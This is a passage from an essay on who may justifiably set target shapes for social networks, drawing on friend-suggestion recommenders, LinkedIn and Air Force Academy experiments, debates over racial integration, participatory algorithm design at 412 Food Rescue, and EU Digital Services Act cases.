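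The participants gave full consent, because they knew the purpose, saw their own network and chose the changes themselves. The contacts they dropped had no say, and neither did the old drinking companions they now saw on different terms. This is right, because nobody needs a friend's permission to drink less or to end a friendship. The contacts had more at stake when participants told the researchers about these people's drinking and drug use. The researchers reduced the privacy risk by asking for first names, initials or descriptions instead of full names. A person's consent can therefore justify changes to their own ties, but the people around them still need their data protected.

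### Ordinary introductions between friends

This reasoning may seem to apply too broadly. When Eve brings Cara and Farid to the same dinner, she has formed an opinion of each, told each about the other, and changed the office's social network without consulting anyone. If software needs so much permission, Eve would seem to need it too. Requiring it of her would be absurd, and would most harm people who rely on friends to meet anyone at all.

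The usual reply is that software works at a different scale. That is a reason for someone to examine the overall pattern of introductions, which no single guest or user can see, but not a reason for one more introduction to need anyone's extra permission. Eve may introduce a few people a year, and if her taste is odd, other hosts have different tastes. A recommender applies one rule to millions of people, so its errors all push in the same direction and can change a community before anybody notices.

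A hidden aim is a stronger reason to treat a recommender differently from a friend. Cara can ask Eve why she seated her beside Farid, and will probably get an honest answer or notice a dishonest one. She usually can't ask a recommender, and the company that runs it may not have told anyone what it is optimising. Friends sometimes hide their aims too, and people resent it when they find out. If Eve had invited Farid because he had promised her a commission on whatever he sold to Cara, Cara's willingness to come to dinner would not excuse the arrangement.

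So the demands should grow with the size of the operation and with what people would mind not knowing. A host introducing two friends needs only ordinary tact. A commercial matchmaker should get both people's consent, give each a say over who sees their profile, and tell them honestly who pays it and for what. A firm or platform that sets out to change a whole community's ties should also announce the aim and consult the community beforehand. Individual refusals can't replace these steps, because even if Eve turns off every suggestion, the office around her will still change if everyone else accepts theirs.

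## Which target shapes can be justified, and who should set them

Anyone trying to change a whole community's ties has to justify both the new pattern and their right to choose it. The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Target-setter | Target shape | Result | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's experiments | LinkedIn's engineers | More weak ties for some members, more strong ties for others | Ties with about ten mutual contacts led to the most job moves | Nobody |
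| Air Force Academy squadrons | The Academy's leaders, with three economists | Study friendships between weak and strong students | Weak students befriended each other, and their grades fell | Apparently nobody |
| Cooperation game with bots | Researchers | Cooperators tied to each other, defectors cut off | 79% cooperated at the end, against 36% without bots | Players, though most did not know about the bots |
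| Health visits in Honduras, microcredit in India | Nobody | None | People lost ties, including some who took no part | Nobody, about their ties |
| Friend suggestions on platforms | Product teams, through a formula | The ties people are likeliest to accept | Groups mix more or less, depending on the ranking | Users, one suggestion at a time |
| *Deutschland spricht* | A news site | Political conversations between strangers | Like-minded pairs grew more extreme, and opposed pairs came no closer | Everyone who took part |
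| Instagram's suggestions | Nobody on purpose | Follows of accounts like those a user already follows | Minors made up 27% of suggestions to groomers | Not the children |
| Boardy | The company | As many introductions as possible | Over 336,000 introductions, with no count of how many lasted | Both people, before each introduction |
| Housing programme in Los Angeles | Each participant | Whatever the participant wanted | Less drinking with the contacts they kept | The participant, but not the contacts |

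The Academy's leaders wanted better grades, the health workers wanted healthier babies, and the lenders wanted borrowers. Like many who set these targets, they were not thinking about ties, but people's ties changed anyway. Nobody in the table asked a community about the overall pattern of ties, and even in Germany and Los Angeles, people agreed only to their own conversations or their own changes.

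The cases differ most in how much power the organisers had, but those with more power did not get better results. The Academy decided where students slept and ate, and its plan failed. The Los Angeles facilitators could only show people diagrams and ask questions, and in that small trial participants changed their habits in the direction they themselves had chosen.

### When the aim comes from outside

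Economists who study networks usually take the aim as given and ask how to reach it. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, ask how a "social planner" with limited resources should change people's ties to get the most of whatever the planner wants. In their model, people put effort into something, such as studying, working or crime, and they put in more when their friends do:

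effort = own motivation + δ × combined effort of friends

Here δ is the strength of friends' influence. Sun and colleagues use the model to find which two people a planner should introduce in order to join two separate communities, and which group of offenders is the one whose removal would reduce crime the most. Picking the most influential offenders one at a time can give the wrong group, because offenders who know each other influence many of the same people.

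Suppose that Eve and Farid had never met, so no tie joined the two floors of the ten-person office. Everyone has a motivation of 1, and δ is 0.1. Introducing Cara to Hugo, who each have the most friends on their floor, would raise the office's total effort by 3.8%. Introducing Ana to Jon, who have only two friends each, would raise it by 2.7%. A firm that wants as much work as possible should therefore introduce Cara to Hugo, while a firm that worries about people with few friends should introduce Ana to Jon. The second choice gives up about one percentage point of extra effort, and the firm still has to decide whether to accept that loss.

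The model also assumes that people keep the ties the planner gives them. The Air Force economists made a similar assumption when they expected weak and strong students to study together.

### Adam Smith's objection to planners

In *The Man of System*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok uses the Air Force experiment to criticize planners. He dislikes the argument that able children should stay in ordinary schools for the sake of their classmates, because "People should not be treated as means," and he quotes Adam Smith's passage about the planner who treats people like chess pieces. He thinks the study was very well done and objects only to the kind of policy it tested.

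The complaint about treating people as means is strongest when a plan takes away a choice, as a ban on leaving a school would. The Academy's plan took away no choice, because its students have to live with someone and a lottery had assigned their squadron-mates before the experiment. That lottery also put some strong students beside weak ones. Random suggestions from a recommender also push the network towards a particular shape, so someone who rejects all targets would have to reject recommenders altogether.

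That reply justifies having a target, but not a company's particular target or its right to choose one. A designed arrangement also needs more justification than a lottery, because it treats people differently based on a forecast.

A lottery does not answer Smith's point about chess pieces, which concerns what planners can know. He thought society would run easily when people's own inclinations agreed with the planner's, and badly when they conflicted. The cases mostly fit this view. In the cooperation game, the bots offered cooperators a chance to drop people who were exploiting them, and cooperators had good reason to accept. The Academy needed strong students to seek out weak ones, which few of them wanted to do. An organiser is therefore more likely to succeed with a target that people would move towards anyway if they had the chance. If organisers could choose only such targets, however,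 they could not try to integrate groups that avoid each other, and some philosophers think justice requires integration.

### Should groups mix?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Imperative of Integration* that a democracy needs its citizens to mix. Krishnamurthy explains in *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration* that Anderson wants people from all walks of life to deal with each other as equals in every institution of civil society, but wants mixing in private life to be voluntary. Anderson thinks integration helps citizens pool what they know, hold each other and their institutions to account, and treat each other as equals. She develops the argument through Black Americans' struggle for equality.

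Her distinction between institutions and private life matters for recommenders. LinkedIn resembles an institution because people find work there, so her argument gives it a stronger reason to aim for mixing than a dating app has. Facebook is harder to place because people use it both for friends and for local groups and causes.

Shrage (2020) sets out the opposing case in *Rethinking the Integration Paradigm of Racial Justice*. The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that segregation is wrong because of the material disadvantage it creates, not because groups live apart. Integration programmes help only a few people at a time, and can leave those few worse off by separating them from the people who supported them.

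Building on Young's argument, the philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that Black families who move to mostly white neighbourhoods face more hostility and lose networks of mutual support. Few white people will live where many Black people do, so in practice integration scatters a small group among a large one and weakens the small group's institutions and political solidarity. Shelby concludes that justice does not require Black Americans to integrate their neighbourhoods, and he defends their choice to live among themselves. In his view, integration policies take an unjust society as given, much as doctors take human anatomy as given when they treat a patient's complaint.

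A recommender that introduces poorer users to richer ones is open to the same criticism, since it does nothing about wages or schools. But if the link Chetty and colleagues found between cross-class friendships and poor children's later incomes is even partly causal, withholding introductions until wages and schools improve would be a mistake.

Other philosophers disagree about whether integration's benefits outweigh its costs. Matthew argues that integration's expected harm to Black people's sense of self-worth outweighs the benefits they can realistically expect. Sharon Stanley objects that this gives too little weight to the benefits of integration and the costs of staying apart. Madva, in *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice*, leans towards Shelby's position but finds many of his criticisms of integration misguided, and wants the debate to rely more on evidence.

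On recommenders, Anderson and Shelby are closer than they first appear. Anderson wants private ties to be voluntary, and Shelby defends people's choice of whom to live among, so neither gives much support to a quota for friendships. A quota also conflicts with the freedom to refuse. In the community of 20 minority and 80 majority members described earlier, everyone has ten friends, and each minority member has four in the majority. A quota that matched random mixing would require eight each, or 160 friendships between the groups. If ten minority members kept their current friends, they would supply only 40 of the 160. The other ten would then need 12 majority friends each but have room for only ten, so the software could meet the quota only by wearing down people who had refused.

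A target based on access avoids this problem. The company would suggest enough people from other groups to everyone who wants to meet them, and anyone who doesn't could say so. It would measure how many people got the introductions they asked for, instead of the share of ties between groups. It would have to ask people what they want rather than infer it from their existing friendships, which partly reflect whom they have had the chance to meet.

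Shelby's defence applies to a disadvantaged group whose members rely on each other, but not to a group that holds most of the good jobs. When members of that second group keep to themselves, everyone else hears of fewer vacancies. A professional network could reasonably let members of a minority ask to meet one another while refusing to let recruiters ask only for people like themselves.

### People with too few ties

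The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that people have a human right against social deprivation, by which she means a lasting lack of adequate opportunities for decent human contact. Because this is a right to opportunities, it doesn't entitle a lonely person to any particular stranger's friendship. It supports guaranteeing people a minimum number of introductions, but not a minimum number of friends. An organiser can accept this right without taking a view on whether groups should mix.

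A person's group can affect how long they stay isolated. In the model in *Evolution of Social Networks* (Alaa, Ahuja and van der Schaar, 2015), newcomers meet one person at a time, either a friend of a friend or a stranger, and form a tie if they gain more from it than they give up. Newcomers from a minority take longer on average to find friends, and so do people with a stronger preference for their own group. Suppose, for example, that a newcomer meets one random person a week and wants five friends from their own group. This takes just over six weeks on average if the group is 80% of the community, and 25 weeks if it is 20%.

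The quickest way to help an isolated member of a minority may be to suggest other members of the same minority, which makes the network more homophilous. When relieving isolation conflicts with reducing homophily, relieving isolation should usually come first. Isolation does more harm to the person concerned, and someone with five friends from their own group still has room for friends from other groups.

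Among the cases, LinkedIn's guaranteed minimum of invitations comes closest to a target of this kind, although it also brought the company more visits. Invitations may not be enough for people who are very lonely, and the web tool that Band and colleagues tested in England did not detectably reduce loneliness. An organiser with this target should check whether people met.

### Five possible target-setters

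Even a good target can come from someone who should not be choosing it.

| Target-setter | What they stand to gain | What they know | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Ties that suit them | Their own wishes, but not the effect on others | The other person in each tie, who can refuse |
| The company | Visits, subscriptions and fees | Who connected on the service, but little of what follows elsewhere | Regulators and courts, and users if they can leave |
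| The employer | Better work, and more knowledge of its staff | Jobs and teams | Courts, and sometimes unions |
| The state | Goals such as more births, or a quieter public | Official statistics, but little about friendships | Voters and courts |
| The community | A network its own members will live in | Who depends on whom | Courts, if it mistreats a minority |

Letting users choose for themselves may be less safe than it seems. Each person controls only their own list, but mild preferences can add up to an overall pattern that no single list shows. This seems to have happened in the university emails that Kossinets and Watts studied. If everybody in an office asked to see slightly more people from their own floor, ties between floors could become rarer without anyone wanting that.

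The company that runs a social network is best able to set a target shape for it, because it can see the whole network and test changes. But it has a conflict of interest. LinkedIn, for example, judged its newer recommender by clicks and subscriptions instead of job moves. An employer has a similar conflict and more power over the people involved, since it can promote or dismiss them.

A democratic government answers to voters. Tokyo's marriage app is open about its aim, and only people who want to marry apply. It would be far more dangerous for a government to choose whom citizens hear from on political questions, because it would be changing the ties of the voters who are supposed to overrule it.

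The community has the best claim to choose the target shape, since its members will live with the result, including those who never get a suggestion from the software. The community is easy to identify in a firm, a village or a university. LinkedIn's members worldwide are not one community in any useful sense, although its engineers in Lagos or its nurses in Manchester might each be one.

Users could control their own suggestions, while the company or employer proposes a few overall patterns and explains their likely effects, and the community chooses among them. The law would rule out some suggestions whatever the community wanted, as the New Mexico order does for suggestions between minors and adults they don't know.

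### How a community can choose

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has tried something close to this with donated food. It collects food that shops are about to throw away and finds organisations such as shelters and food pantries to take it. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to share the food more fairly, but choosing nearby recipients saves volunteers driving time, and donors are often in richer areas. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved decide how to balance need against distance.

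They recruited 23 participants from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Over the course of a year the participants went through these steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which one should get a donation. The pairs differed in travel time, poverty rate, recent donations and similar factors.
2. Software learned a model of each person's choices. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and those who completed every session picked whichever version represented them better.
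3. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients.
4. The Borda rule combined the rankings. With ten options, for example, a first place earns nine points, a second place eight, and so on down to zero.
5. A member of staff saw the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation, and made the final choice.

Participants thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes, compared with about 2% for each donor.

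Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Inequality was 42 under the algorithm and 68 under the staff's decisions, on a scale where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, but one volunteer came to trust the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

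One staff member also found that her written rules favoured poor areas while her choices between particular recipients favoured short journeys. She decided that her choices represented her better. People asked about friendship might likewise support a mixed office in principle but choose familiar colleagues each time. An organiser would do well to ask about both principles and particular choices, and to show people where their answers differ.

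These results come from replaying old records, because the charity had not yet used the algorithm on new donations. The people who eat the food took no part in the design. The charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white.

Friendship would also be harder to put to a vote because a person, unlike a food pantry, may not want to be chosen. Participants should therefore compare whole patterns, such as more ties between floors or more introductions for newcomers, and never rank named colleagues. The voting weights would also need rethinking, because an employer with 46% of the votes would have nearly half the say over which of its staff become friends.

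### When a majority wants to exclude

Suppose the community of 80 majority and 20 minority members votes by the Borda rule on whether its recommender should suggest more ties between the groups, carry on as before, or stop suggesting minority members to the majority. If all 80 majority members rank exclusion first and mixing last, and all 20 minority members do the reverse, exclusion wins with 160 points, against 100 for carrying on and 40 for mixing.

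If the majority is less united, and 32 of the 80 put carrying on first and exclusion last, carrying on wins with 132 points to exclusion's 96. The Borda rule tends to reward compromises, but a minority cannot count on having 32 allies. Giving each group half the votes, following Lee and colleagues' weighting, does not solve the problem either, because all three options would tie if the majority were united.

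Some options should therefore never be put to a vote. Lee and colleagues recognise that participants may hold socially unacceptable views, and suggest limiting votes to what "public reason" allows, meaning principles that everyone can accept. They don't specify how to set that limit, and they did not test the method on a polarised group. For recommenders, a workable minimum would be that no vote may override an individual's refusal or make a group harder to find against its members' wishes.

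The opposite danger is that participants decide nothing. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews later projects and finds that they vary widely and share no set of principles. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that developers, short of time and money, often use other people or algorithms as stand-ins for the people affected. WeBuildAI used both kinds of stand-in. Charity workers spoke for clients, and models voted for participants, who could at least check their models.

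The research institute Data & Society (2023) cites Alex Ahmed's warning that symbolic power can defuse protest and organising. Its project page, *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability*, warns that public input can become "a permission structure to justify bad outcomes". An employer could easily hold a workshop on friendships between floors, then use the attendance list as proof of support. The organiser should therefore state before any vote what the result will oblige it to do.

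### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has four articles that bear on how companies set targets:

- Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms, in plain language, the main criteria their recommenders use and any options users have to change them. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover are exempt, which may include many AI matchmakers.
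- Article 34 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the serious risks of their services every year. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's well-being, and the assessment must consider the platform's recommenders.
- Article 35 requires those platforms to reduce the risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, such as changing the algorithm.
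- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

The Act defines a recommender as a system that suggests or ranks "information". A suggested profile is information, so these duties should cover suggested friends, even if the wording fits posts and products more naturally. But none of the four articles requires a company to justify its target or ask users about it. LinkedIn could explain that it ranks people by how likely an invitation is to be sent and accepted, without saying how this changes the network. A version without profiling isn't neutral either. For example, a list of popular accounts would concentrate attention on a few people.

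In 2026, enforcement reached suggestions of people, at least where children were concerned. On 26 March, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Snapchat. Its notice, *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules* (2026), mentions grooming and recruitment for crime. The Commission suspects, among other faults, that Snapchat's "Find Friends" feature automatically recommends children and teenagers to other users, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Snapchat’s compliance with DSA*. The proceedings were still open in September, Dina (2026) reported in *Snap launches a planning tool for organising meet-ups with friends*.

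A case against TikTok raises a similar problem. The European Commission's concern in *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (24 July 2026) is that minors can make their accounts public. TikTok can then recommend the videos of 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, so strangers find the teenagers through their videos rather than through a list of suggested friends.

The Commission's other recent cases concern content and design, and none addresses how friend suggestions shape adults' ties. In July it issued preliminary findings on addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommenders. In November its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* dealt with "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026),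 this was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and the company had yet to face far-reaching consequences.

The European Commission could still use the Digital Services Act against a platform whose suggestions isolated a minority, provided it accepted isolation as one of the risks in Article 34. On 3 December, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts, which had stayed largely unchanged through four annual risk reports. Meta can now reply, and if the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. If isolation counted as a risk, companies would have to measure the shape of their networks, which most of them have little reason to do now.

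### Tests for a defensible target

The arguments above suggest five questions to ask about any target:

- **Is it public?** The people affected should be able to find out what the target is and how the organiser pursues it.
- **Does it survive refusals?** If it fails as soon as some people say no, as a quota for friendships does, the organiser will be tempted to override them.
- **Do those who would pay most have a say that others cannot outvote?** This matters most when a large group chooses for a small one.
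- **Does the organiser check?** People do not move like chess pieces, so the organiser needs a comparison group, and has to measure the ties of people outside the plan as well as those in it.
- **Can someone else stop it?** The organiser usually gains from continuing.

The Air Force Academy did best at checking its results, because it had a comparison group and the researchers stopped when they saw the harm. But they asked about friendships too late to help the two cohorts involved. The plan also depended on students forming friendships they were free to refuse, and many refused. The weakest students had the most to lose but apparently no say, and the published study mentions no way for them to appeal. A better design might have kept the random squadrons and invited students of all abilities to join small study groups with shared coursework. Students could have declined, and the Academy could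 still have compared the grades of those who joined with those of volunteers who lost a draw for places.

LinkedIn's guaranteed minimum of invitations is easier to justify. Members still choose whom to invite and whether to accept, and the guarantee works even if many refuse. Active members lose only a few of their more promising suggestions. The engineers tested it against a comparison group, although they counted invitations and visits, not job moves. But LinkedIn's staff described the target in a research paper that few members will ever read, and members can neither vote on the minimum nor ask for a higher one. LinkedIn could fix most of these problems without changing the algorithm by telling members about the guarantee, letting them turn it off for themselves, and publishing data on whether the people it helps find work.
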